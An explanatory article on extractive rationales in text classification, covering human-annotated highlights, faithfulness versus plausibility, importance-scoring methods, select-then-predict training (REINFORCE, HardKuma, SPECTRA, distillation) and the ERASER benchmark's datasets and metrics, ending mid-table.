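# Extractive rationales: how models select words of the input as justification, and how the ERASER benchmark tests them

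## What an extractive rationale is and why selecting one is hard

An extractive rationale is a small part of an input text, selected as the justification for a model's prediction about that text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gives the example of a beer review that describes the beer's colour in one sentence and its aroma in another, and gives five stars for look and four for smell. A model that predicts the five stars for look should also select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as its rationale. The rationale for the smell rating should come from the sentence on aroma, so one text can have several rationales, each for a different prediction.

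An extractive rationale consists only of words taken from the input, unlike an explanation that a model writes in its own words. Lei and colleagues add that it should be short and that the selected words alone should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the term "highlight explanations", which also covers methods that mark pairs of words or phrases.

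A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, that records which tokens are in the rationale. This is called a hard selection because each token is either in or out. Many methods for finding which tokens mattered instead give each token an importance score, which is a continuous number. Some models have a selector, which chooses the rationale, and a predictor, which receives only the chosen tokens and makes the prediction. Lei and colleagues call these parts the generator and the encoder, and other papers use other names.

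### Rationales from human annotators

Rationales were first used in text classification to train better classifiers, before anyone built neural networks to produce them. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, were motivated by the cost of labelled data. A person who labels a film review as positive or negative has already read it and found reasons for the label, so marking those reasons should take little extra work. In their guidelines, they asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film, such as "The romance was enchanting". Annotators had to mark enough to support the label convincingly, but they didn't need to find every piece of evidence.

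One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews in this way, with an average of 8.55 rationales in each. The team then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and called these copies contrast examples. They trained a support vector machine, which here adds up one learned weight per word, to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review with word vector x and a copy with word vector v, the extra training condition is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where w is the vector of weights and μ is the required margin. With 1,600 training reviews, adding the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of those reviews, accuracy was 91.7%. Three of the four people in a timing study needed roughly twice as long to label and highlight as to label alone.

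The same experiments showed that human highlights are incomplete. When Zaidan and colleagues cut the rationales out of the training reviews, an ordinary classifier did markedly worse, so the highlights held much of the usable evidence. It did even worse when they trained it on the rationales alone. One annotator marked about 5 passages per review, while another marked more than 11. Of the first annotator's highlights, 91% overlapped with something another person had marked. In four cases, one annotator's evidence for a positive label overlapped with another's evidence for a negative one. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later treated highlighting as a random process in which an annotator who knows the right classifier reveals some of its evidence.

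Lei and colleagues instead trained their model on only texts and star ratings, with no highlights, so it has to find the rationales itself.

### Plausible rationales and faithful ones

A model's rationale can be good in two senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

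An explanation can be faithful to a classifier without being plausible to a human reader. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of posts it had not been trained on. For one post, the paper's explanation method ranked "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words. These words come from message headers, and no human annotator would highlight them. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a classifier trained on them could be expected to rely on it. The explanation was implausible but, on this evidence, faithful, and so it revealed that the classifier was useless despite its high accuracy.

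The opposite failure, a convincing rationale that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning, is harder to notice. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, imagines a sentiment model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a positive review. If its rationale also contains ordinary words of praise, a reader will assume the model relied on those and overlook "bottle". Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

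Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect every explanation to lose some information about the model, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, rather than pass or fail it. Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in 2026.

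### How a token gets its score

Attention weights, input gradients and a method called LIME are three common sources of importance scores.

Attention is a part of the network that combines the tokens' vectors into a weighted average, with weights that sum to one. Each token's weight serves as its score. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) gives the usual form for simple text classifiers: the weight of token i is α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k), where e_i is a learned measure of the token's relevance. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have many layers of attention with several parallel "heads" in each, so researchers must choose which weights to use. In its experiments with the Transformer model BERT, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) takes the next-to-last layer's weights from a special classification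 marker to each token and averages them over the heads.

A gradient score measures how sensitive the network's output is to each input token. The network represents each token as a vector, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that vector changes slightly. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, approximate the output after a small change ΔX as f(X + ΔX) ≈ f(X) + ∇f(X)·ΔX and use the length of the gradient for token i as its score. The score describes the effect of tiny changes to a vector, whereas replacing or deleting a word is a much larger change.

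LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random sets of words from the text and records the model's prediction for each altered version. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to versions close to the original and limiting the number of words the linear model may use. Each word's score is its coefficient, which is positive if the word supports the predicted class and negative if it counts against it.

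These methods often disagree. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not make attention useless as an explanation, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one. For Transformers, Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output.

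Another problem with attention scores is that they are hard to attribute to individual words. After the first layer of a Transformer, the vector at a token's position also contains information from the tokens around it. Jain and colleagues argue that a weight on that vector reflects unknown interactions among all the tokens, so a heat map that shows the weight on the original word is misleading. In the beer review, a large weight on "color" might be due in large part to "pleasant".

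Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT with a version of the gradient score. After the first layer, the token at a given position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there. The share fell to 14.4% at layer six and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions. A simple linear transformation could still recover the original word from the final vector 93% of the time.

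The pattern of mixing in later models makes highlights harder to interpret. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families of language models, this worked best from determiners and punctuation marks and poorly from nouns. When they deleted function words and punctuation from exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 35.1%, though this is weaker evidence because the deletions also made the text ungrammatical. If a comma's vector stores much of the clause before it, a high attention weight on the comma may mean that the clause mattered.

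Input gradients and LIME avoid this problem because they alter the raw tokens before any mixing takes place. But they still score each word separately, and Sun notes that single-token scores cannot capture words that influence a prediction jointly.

### Two routes to a rationale

A post hoc method selects a rationale after a trained model has read the whole text and made its prediction. The method scores the tokens by importance, and a rule then selects some of them, such as the few highest-scoring tokens or the best unbroken stretch. This works on existing models without retraining and leaves their predictions unchanged. Its weakness is that the prediction may depend on words outside the rationale, because the model could also use every other word in the text.

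A select-then-predict model is structured so that its prediction depends on the rationale. The selector reads the text and passes a subset to the predictor, which sees nothing else; in Camburu's notation, m(x) = pred(sel(x)). DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call such explanations faithful by construction in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. This guarantee applies to the predictor but not to the selector, which has read the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a model is interpretable by design as unproven until someone tests it.

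Select-then-predict models need a yes-or-no choice for each token to guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected ones. If a token is merely scaled down to 1% of its normal strength, a neural network can learn to amplify it, so unselected tokens must be set to exactly zero. A post hoc method can stop at a heat map if the goal is only to visualize the scores. But a test that deletes the rationale, or deletes everything else, needs a definite list of tokens, and so does a direct comparison with the passages that a human annotator marked.

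Selecting the words with the highest importance scores can miss words the model relied on. Camburu describes a toy sentiment model that outputs 0.9 if the text contains "very good", failing that 0.7 if it contains "nice", failing that 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For the sentence "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model outputs 0.9 because of the words "very" and "good". Shapley values, which score a word by averaging its effect over all combinations of the other words, are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". Selecting the two highest-scoring words gives the rationale "good" and "nice", for which the model outputs only 0.7. The scores are correct, but "nice" gets its score from combinations that lack the full phrase "very good", which the actual sentence contains.

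For a select-then-predict model, the hard choice also interferes with training. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved a little and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Suppose a selector gives a token a score of 0.62 and keeps every token above 0.5. A small change in a parameter may raise the score to 0.63, but the token stays in, the predictor receives the same text, and the error does not change, so the derivative is zero. At 0.5, the mask jumps from 0 to 1 and the derivative does not exist. In both cases, gradient descent cannot use the predictor's error to work out how to adjust the selector.

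Human highlights would solve this, because the selector could then learn each token's label directly, but most datasets have labels only for whole texts. Lei and colleagues therefore let the selector assign probabilities and draw the mask z at random, which makes the expected cost, Σ_z p(z|x)·cost(z), a smooth function of the selector's parameters. But the sum runs over every possible mask, and a text of n tokens has 2^n of them. Their beer reviews average 145 tokens, and a review of that length has about 4 × 10^43 masks. They therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks. Jain and colleagues describe this kind of training as high in variance and very sensitive to its settings.

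## Training the selector and the predictor together: Lei et al. (2016) and HardKuma

Lei and colleagues train both parts of their model at once by giving every mask a cost. For a text x with true rating y and a mask z, the cost is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the predictor's squared error when it receives only the selected words. The second term adds λ₁ for every selected word. Without it, the selector could keep the whole text, and the model would become an ordinary text classifier. The third term adds λ₂ wherever the mask switches from 0 to 1 or back, which favours phrases over scattered words. Training minimises the expected sum of the three terms.

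In the seven words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color with", the mask 0110010 keeps "very", "pleasant" and "color". With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are among the values in the paper's beer-review experiments, its three selected words and four switches give a penalty of 3 × 0.0003 + 4 × 0.0006 = 0.0033. The mask 0111110 also keeps "ruby" and "red-amber", but its penalty is lower, at 5 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0027, because closing the gap removes two switches. When λ₂ is twice λ₁, closing any gap of up to three words lowers the penalty. These amounts matter because ratings in the experiment run from 0 to 1, and a good predictor's mean squared error is only about 0.009.

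The selector is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and assigns each word a probability of being selected. In the simpler version, each word is then selected independently of the others. In the other version, each word's probability also depends on which earlier words were selected.

### The REINFORCE gradient and its noise

The predictor's gradient is easy to estimate: draw a mask, treat it as fixed and differentiate the error as usual. The selector's parameters θ are harder to train because they affect the cost only by making some masks likelier than others. For them,

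∇ Σ_z p(z|x) cost(z) = Σ_z cost(z) ∇p(z|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) cost(z) ∇log p(z|x)

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The last step uses the identity ∇log p = ∇p / p. The result is again an average over masks, so a program can draw a few masks, compute cost(z) ∇log p(z|x) for each and take the mean. Ronald Williams published this estimator, REINFORCE, in 1992. It needs the value of the cost but not its derivative with respect to the mask.

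The gradient estimate is right on average, but single samples can be far off. For example, suppose a text has one word, which the selector keeps with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.30 with the word and 0.32 without it. If the selector computes the probability from a score with the logistic function, the derivative of the mask's log probability with respect to that score is 0.5 when the mask keeps the word and −0.5 when it drops it. A sample that keeps the word gives 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and a sample that drops it gives 0.32 × (−0.5) = −0.16. The true gradient is the mean of the two, −0.005. Each sample is therefore about 30 times too large in magnitude, and half of the samples have the wrong sign.

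Subtracting a typical cost, here 0.31, from each sample's cost removes the variation in this example, since both samples then give exactly −0.005. This correction, called a baseline, does not change the average. It helps less with a real review, where about 145 choices share a single cost. If a mask drops the phrase about colour along with a hundred irrelevant words, the error counts against all of those omissions equally, and it takes many samples to separate their effects. Lei and colleagues suggest this kind of variance reduction as a possible improvement to their training.

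### The beer-review experiment

The experiment used about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, with separate star ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. Earlier researchers had labeled each sentence in 994 of the reviews with the aspect it describes. Lei and colleagues used these labels only for testing.

The ratings for different aspects were correlated, at 63.5% on average, because a beer that looks good usually also smells good. A model could therefore predict the rating for look fairly well from the sentence about smell. To reduce this problem, the team fitted a linear regression that predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and kept the reviews it predicted worst. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because it remained too closely tied to the overall rating.

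Lei et al. (2016) measured precision, the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. They compared their model with a support vector machine over single words and word pairs, and with a network that selected the words with the highest attention weights. All the models selected 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
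|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Trained selector, independent choices | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Trained selector, dependent choices | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selector learned to find the right sentences from ratings alone, but the test doesn't check which words it picks within them. A selector that chose only "a" and "the" from the sentence on appearance would score 100%. The labels also record only what a sentence is about, so they can't show which words justify four stars rather than two. The high precision was measured after the filtering had removed much of the incentive to select from the wrong sentence.

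Lei and colleagues also tested rationales on finding similar questions on the technical forum AskUbuntu, a task with no human labels for evidence. They scored each system by mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top of the list. Using the full body of each question gave a score of 53.0. A selector that kept 11.6% of the words gave 54.6, and one that kept 32.8% gave 55.6, so removing text made retrieval slightly better. Using question titles, which people write as summaries, gave 60.0.

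### HardKuma: exact zeros with a usable gradient

An alternative to REINFORCE is to draw random noise that doesn't depend on any parameter, then compute the mask from the noise and the selector's output with a smooth function. Gradients can pass through that function as usual. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) reuses Lei et al.'s model with one such method, the "Gumbel trick", for faster and more stable convergence. In its basic form, the Gumbel trick produces mask values strictly between 0 and 1, so it never removes a token completely.

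Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution called HardKuma that does produce exact zeros and ones. For each token, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution. This is a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, excluding both ends. The program then takes three steps:

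1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
2. Stretch the interval so that it extends beyond 0 and 1. With the limits −0.1 and 1.1, t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Clip the result: h = min(1, max(0, t)). Everything below 0 becomes exactly 0, and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

For a token with a = b = 0.5, three draws give the following values.

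| u | k | t | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The probability that k falls below c is 1 − (1 − c^a)^b, which gives the chance of each outcome. The token gets exactly 0 when k is below 0.1/1.2, which happens with probability 0.157. It gets exactly 1 with probability 0.206 and a value in between with probability 0.637. The selector can put nearly all of the probability on 0 or on 1 by changing a and b.

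The clipping function has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 0 outside that range. The selector therefore learns from the predictor's error only through draws that land between 0 and 1, because draws clipped to exactly 0 or 1 give no gradient for a and b. The slope is undefined at t = 0 and t = 1, but the chance that a draw equals either value before clipping is zero.

The length penalty also becomes smooth. A token is unselected only if its value is exactly 0, so the expected number of selected tokens is the sum of 1 − P(h = 0) over all tokens in the text. The token in the example contributes 0.843. A similar formula gives the expected number of switches between selected and unselected tokens. Lei and colleagues instead count selected tokens and switches in each sampled mask, which adds noise to the gradient.

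Choosing λ₁ in the original model takes trial and error, because nobody knows in advance how much text a given penalty per word will leave. Bastings and colleagues instead set a target share of text and adjust the penalty during training, a method called Lagrangian relaxation. They add λ·(R − target) to the prediction loss, where R is the expected share of selected text. Training updates the selector and predictor to lower this total, and updates λ to raise it. So λ, and with it the penalty on selected text, rises when the selector keeps too much text and falls when it keeps too little. When Bastings and colleagues tried this method with the REINFORCE model, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

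At test time, the program picks the most likely of three outcomes for each token instead of drawing at random: exactly 0, exactly 1 or a value in between. If a value in between is most likely, the token gets the mean of its Kumaraswamy distribution, which is 0.53 for a = b = 0.5. The final mask can therefore contain fractions, and the evaluation counts every token with a non-zero value as selected.

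On the beer reviews, HardKuma's precision was 98.1% for look, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The paper's own version of the REINFORCE model scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% with the same amounts of text. HardKuma's ratings were also more accurate when it kept little text, but the difference shrank as both models kept more. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma classified 45.8% correctly using about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE model and 47.4% for a model that read every word. Most of the words HardKuma dropped were ones people had labelled neutral.

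HardKuma changes both the gradient and the control of length, so these results don't isolate the effect of the gradient. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, compare the gradients more directly, though in a post hoc setting. They took a trained sentiment classifier and looked for the smallest set of words that would preserve its prediction. For sentences of up to 25 words, they could find the true optimum by exhaustive search. A stretched and clipped distribution similar to HardKuma found an optimal set for only 33% of these sentences, and REINFORCE, even with a baseline, did so for 9%. Noisy gradients thus seem to be an obstacle, though not the only one.

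### SPECTRA: selection without sampling

HardKuma still trains on random masks. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, remove the sampling altogether. Their selector gives each token a score s_i, and the mask is the solution of an optimisation problem: choose values z_i between 0 and 1 that maximise

Σ_i s_i z_i + Σ_i r z_i z_{i+1} − ½ Σ_i z_i²

while the sum of the z_i stays within a budget B. The second term rewards the selection of neighbouring tokens. The third makes the solution change gradually with the scores, so that it has a useful gradient.

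Consider­ing only the scores and the budget, and not the reward for neighbours, three tokens might have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 with a budget of 1. The solution subtracts 0.3 from every score and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At test time, SPECTRA divides the scores by 0.001 before solving the problem. The scores become 900, 700 and 100, and the solution is 1, 0 and 0, so the soft mask used in training becomes a hard selection whose length the user set in advance.

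Guerreiro and Martins compared the methods on five datasets and trained every model five times from random starting points. Their REINFORCE models tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so the researchers had to fix the length of the selection at test time, for example by taking the highest-scoring words. The table gives results for hotel reviews, where the task was to judge the hotel's location, and for beer reviews. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. "Agreement" is the F1 between the selected words and the sentences that people had marked. The ranges show the worst and best of the five runs.

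| Method | Hotels: prediction F1 | Hotels: agreement | Beer: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, highest-scoring words | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

SPECTRA's main advantage is consistency. On the beer reviews, HardKuma's best run matched people's selections far better than any run of SPECTRA, but its worst run had an agreement of zero, and the paper reports that HardKuma selected nothing from some starting points. On the hotel reviews, HardKuma matched people's selections better on average. Adding a baseline to REINFORCE did not help there, as its prediction score fell from 0.66 to 0.56. Yet on news topics, REINFORCE did almost as well as a full-text model, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.93, so its failures depend heavily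 on the data.

SPECTRA is slower because it solves an optimisation problem for every text. One pass through the training data of IMDB film reviews took 600 seconds with SPECTRA and 120 with either HardKuma or REINFORCE. On short sentences, SPECTRA took 20 seconds and HardKuma 18. In a single run on IMDB, SPECTRA scored 0.891 whether it could keep 2% of the words or 20%. A long film review evidently contains far more evidence than a classifier needs, so many different rationales could support the same prediction.

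*On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou et al., 2022) later tested HardKuma and SPECTRA on texts written after their training data. The results varied by task. HardKuma's score on news topics fell from 85% on the original test set to 77% on the newest articles, while SPECTRA improved on newer reviews of pantry products. Zhao and colleagues advise relying on these models for newer text only if they match a model that reads the full text when both are tested on text from the training period.

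### A test with planted words

In a natural review, nobody knows for certain which words determine the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by choosing those words themselves. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, so the original text no longer predicted the label. Then they changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model that gets nearly all the labels right must be using the articles.

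They trained a REINFORCE selector and a HardKuma selector on these reviews. They removed the penalty on breaks, because articles are scattered through a text, and replaced the length penalty with a penalty on how far the share of selected words was from a target. This made training much more stable, especially for REINFORCE. All the models had an accuracy above 97%.

Articles made up 7.9% of the words, and the targets ranged from 7% to 15%. Both selectors came close to the best possible result, choosing almost only articles when the target was low and finding nearly all of them when it was high. The exception was HardKuma at the 7% target, which tended to select the first few words of each review along with some articles. Attention weights did much worse on the same data. Articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs, hardly more than their share of the text.

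In a second test, Zhou and colleagues split each review in half. In one half, the articles depended on the label as before. In the other, they replaced every article with a single one chosen at random, so these articles carried no information about the label. The selectors still chose almost only articles, but they included some of the useless ones and missed some that mattered. The REINFORCE selector made these mistakes more often.

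Select-then-predict models therefore don't guarantee that the predictor uses every selected word, and a reader can't tell which ones it ignored. In the second test, a reader who saw articles highlighted in both halves would wrongly conclude that both halves affected the prediction. The planted signal was also easy to find because it was a single common word, so the test doesn't show how well the selectors would find evidence that is spread over a phrase or expressed in many different ways.

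### Learning to select from a larger model

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, trace the difficulty of joint training to a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector learns which words matter from the predictor's error, but the predictor learns the task only from the words it receives. Early in training, both perform poorly. A predictor trained mostly on useless words does not make smaller errors when it receives a good selection, so its error gives the selector little signal for improving.

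They expected this to harm smaller networks more, and their results agree. They trained three sizes of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dividing each image into 196 patches. They also trained select-then-predict versions that kept about 15% of the patches. Accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for the largest network, 9.2 for the middle one and 17.1 for the smallest. For BERT models that kept 10% of the tokens in IMDB film reviews, the corresponding falls were 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 points.

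Their remedy is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They first train the teacher, a large select-then-predict model, in the usual way. They then train the student on a weighted sum of two losses. The first, with a weight of 0.3, is the student's prediction error plus a penalty for missing the target length. The second, with a weight of 0.7, measures how much the student's probabilities for selecting each token and for each class differ from the teacher's.

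Dai and Goebel use the Gumbel trick with the straight-through estimator for the masks. The predictor receives a mask of exact zeros and ones, but the gradient calculation treats the mask as if it were the soft values from before rounding. A temperature setting controls how soft those values are. It falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the values the student learns to match gradually move closer to 0 or 1.

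| Dataset and student | Full input | Selection, no teacher | Selection, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| IMDB, BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT Small | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT Tiny | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |

On IMDB, the students that learned from a teacher did better with 10% of the text than networks of the same size did with all of it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the full-text networks had no teacher.

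In further experiments on CIFAR-10, imitating only the teacher's selections raised the smallest student's accuracy to 93.0%, nearly the full benefit. Imitating only the teacher's class probabilities gave 65%, worse than with no teacher. A student that learned from another model of its own size reached 82%, so extra guidance helps a little, but most of the improvement depends on a better teacher. This supports the diagnosis that once the student has roughly learned what to select, the rest of the task is much easier. Imitation alone, without the student's own loss, gave 92.8%. That setup resembles the method of Jain and colleagues, who train the two parts separately.

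Distillation doesn't solve the problem for the teacher, which still has to learn selection and prediction at once. Dai and Goebel tested only teachers and students with the same general architecture. They also judged rationales only by the predictor's accuracy at a given rationale length, arguing that people may not recognise the patterns a model has found in the data. But a selector can achieve high accuracy by signalling the label through its choice of words. Dai and Goebel acknowledge this risk and argue that imitating a teacher limits the student's freedom to do this, but they don't test the claim. A student that copies its teacher's selections could also copy any such signal.

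## The ERASER benchmark: seven datasets and agreement with human annotators

Before ERASER, researchers who built selectors each chose their own data and way of judging rationales, such as the precision test on beer reviews. To make results comparable, DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets into one format, with a text, a label and a human-marked rationale for each example. They added metrics and baseline models, and named the collection ERASER, short for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning.

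The ERASER team took inspiration from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that had driven rapid progress in language models. But they were wary of ranking models by a single number and preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board". They also published the test answers, partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled. Language models trained on web text since then may have seen those answers.

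### The datasets

| Dataset | Task | Average text length (tokens) | Share of text marked | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% | In some validation and test texts |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% | In some test texts |
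| Movie Reviews | Classify a film review as positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | In all test texts |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | More or less |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is correct | 303 | 17.4% | More or less |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 27.3% | More or less |

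The shares are for the training texts. Each e-SNLI example consists of two sentences, and 16 tokens is the average for one of them.

The rationales vary as much as the texts do. The average marked passage has 110 tokens in BoolQ, 39 in Evidence Inference and fewer than 2 in e-SNLI. Movie Reviews contains the reviews that Zaidan and colleagues highlighted, and a typical rationale there is a phrase of about 8 tokens. In most of the other datasets, people marked whole sentences.

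Some datasets needed a lot of work. The full Wikipedia articles used for BoolQ had not been kept, so DeYoung and colleagues downloaded a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and searched it for the passage that best matched each original one. They dropped an example if the best match was not close enough. They removed the claims labelled "not enough info" from FEVER. In MultiRC, they turned each proposed answer into a separate example. The rationale is attached to the question, so right and wrong answers to the same question have the same marked sentences.

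The highlighting rules in e-SNLI depend on the label. If the second sentence contradicts the first, annotators had to highlight at least one word in each. If the pair was neutral, they could highlight words only in the second. The position of the highlights can therefore reveal the label, whatever the highlighted words mean.

### Paying people to mark all the evidence

A person who marks only enough evidence to justify a label leaves other good evidence unmarked. If a model then selects a different but equally valid sentence, it loses precision for choosing an unmarked sentence and recall for missing the marked one. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive annotation in the three datasets with the longest texts.

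Two fluent English speakers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, annotated all 200 film reviews in the test set. They were paid $8.50 an hour, and each review took about five minutes. Four medical professionals, also from Upwork, annotated 125 of the clinical-trial articles. Each article took 31 minutes and cost about $13. Only one person read each article, so agreement between the experts can't be measured.

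For BoolQ, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, annotated each of 199 texts for $1.50 per text. Each text took 21 minutes on average, so the pay was about $4.30 an hour, which DeYoung and colleagues say was less than they intended. These texts had 800 to 1,500 tokens, well below the BoolQ average, so the exhaustive annotations cover the easier end of the dataset.

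Exhaustive annotation raised the share of text marked in the validation set from 1.4% to 4.5% for Evidence Inference and from about 7% to 19% for film reviews. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reports a larger difference for film reviews, with 7.2% of words marked in the original annotations and 31.4% in the new test annotations. A model trained on the original highlights will therefore tend to select far too little text on the test set.

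### How well people agreed

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.62 for both BoolQ and CoS-E, 0.71 for film reviews, 0.73 for MultiRC, 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.85 for FEVER. They describe all six scores as substantial or better.

The agreement figures are less reliable than they appear. The FEVER figure comes from 24 texts. For BoolQ and the film reviews, the team compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote. With two annotators, a majority requires both, so each will have marked nearly everything in the majority rationale. This probably explains why recall on the film reviews was 0.989. Precision is more informative. It was 0.693, so about 31% of what one annotator marked was not in the majority rationale.

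### Three ways to score agreement

ERASER has two metrics for hard selections and one for importance scores. Suppose a person marks six words in the beer review, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and a model selects four, "ruby red-amber color with". The two selections share three words.

- **Token precision** is the share of the model's words that the person also marked: 3/4 = 0.75.
- **Token recall** is the share of the person's words that the model found: 3/6 = 0.5.
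- **Token F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.6.
- **Intersection over union** divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either span: 3/7 = 0.43.

The second metric for hard selections, overlap F1, counts a model's span as a match if its intersection over union with some human span is above 0.5. In the example, the intersection over union is 0.43, so the span doesn't match and the overlap F1 is 0. If the model also selects "pleasant", the intersection over union rises to 4/7 = 0.57 and the overlap F1 rises to 1, while token F1 rises from 0.6 to 0.73. When a text has several spans, precision is the share of the model's spans that match a human span, and recall is the share of human spans that the model matched.

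Overlap F1 also penalises scattered words. A model that selects "a", "pleasant" and "red-amber" has a token precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a token F1 of 0.67. But each word is a separate span with an intersection over union of only 1/6, so the overlap F1 is 0.

ERASER evaluates importance scores using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It ranks the tokens by score and computes precision and recall at each cut-off in the list. If a person marked two of five tokens and the model ranks them first and third, precision is 1 at the first marked token and 2/3 at the second, and averaging these gives an area of 0.83. On a long text, a random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens that people marked, so an AUPRC means little unless it is compared with that share.

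DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME as sources of importance scores for the same classifier.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
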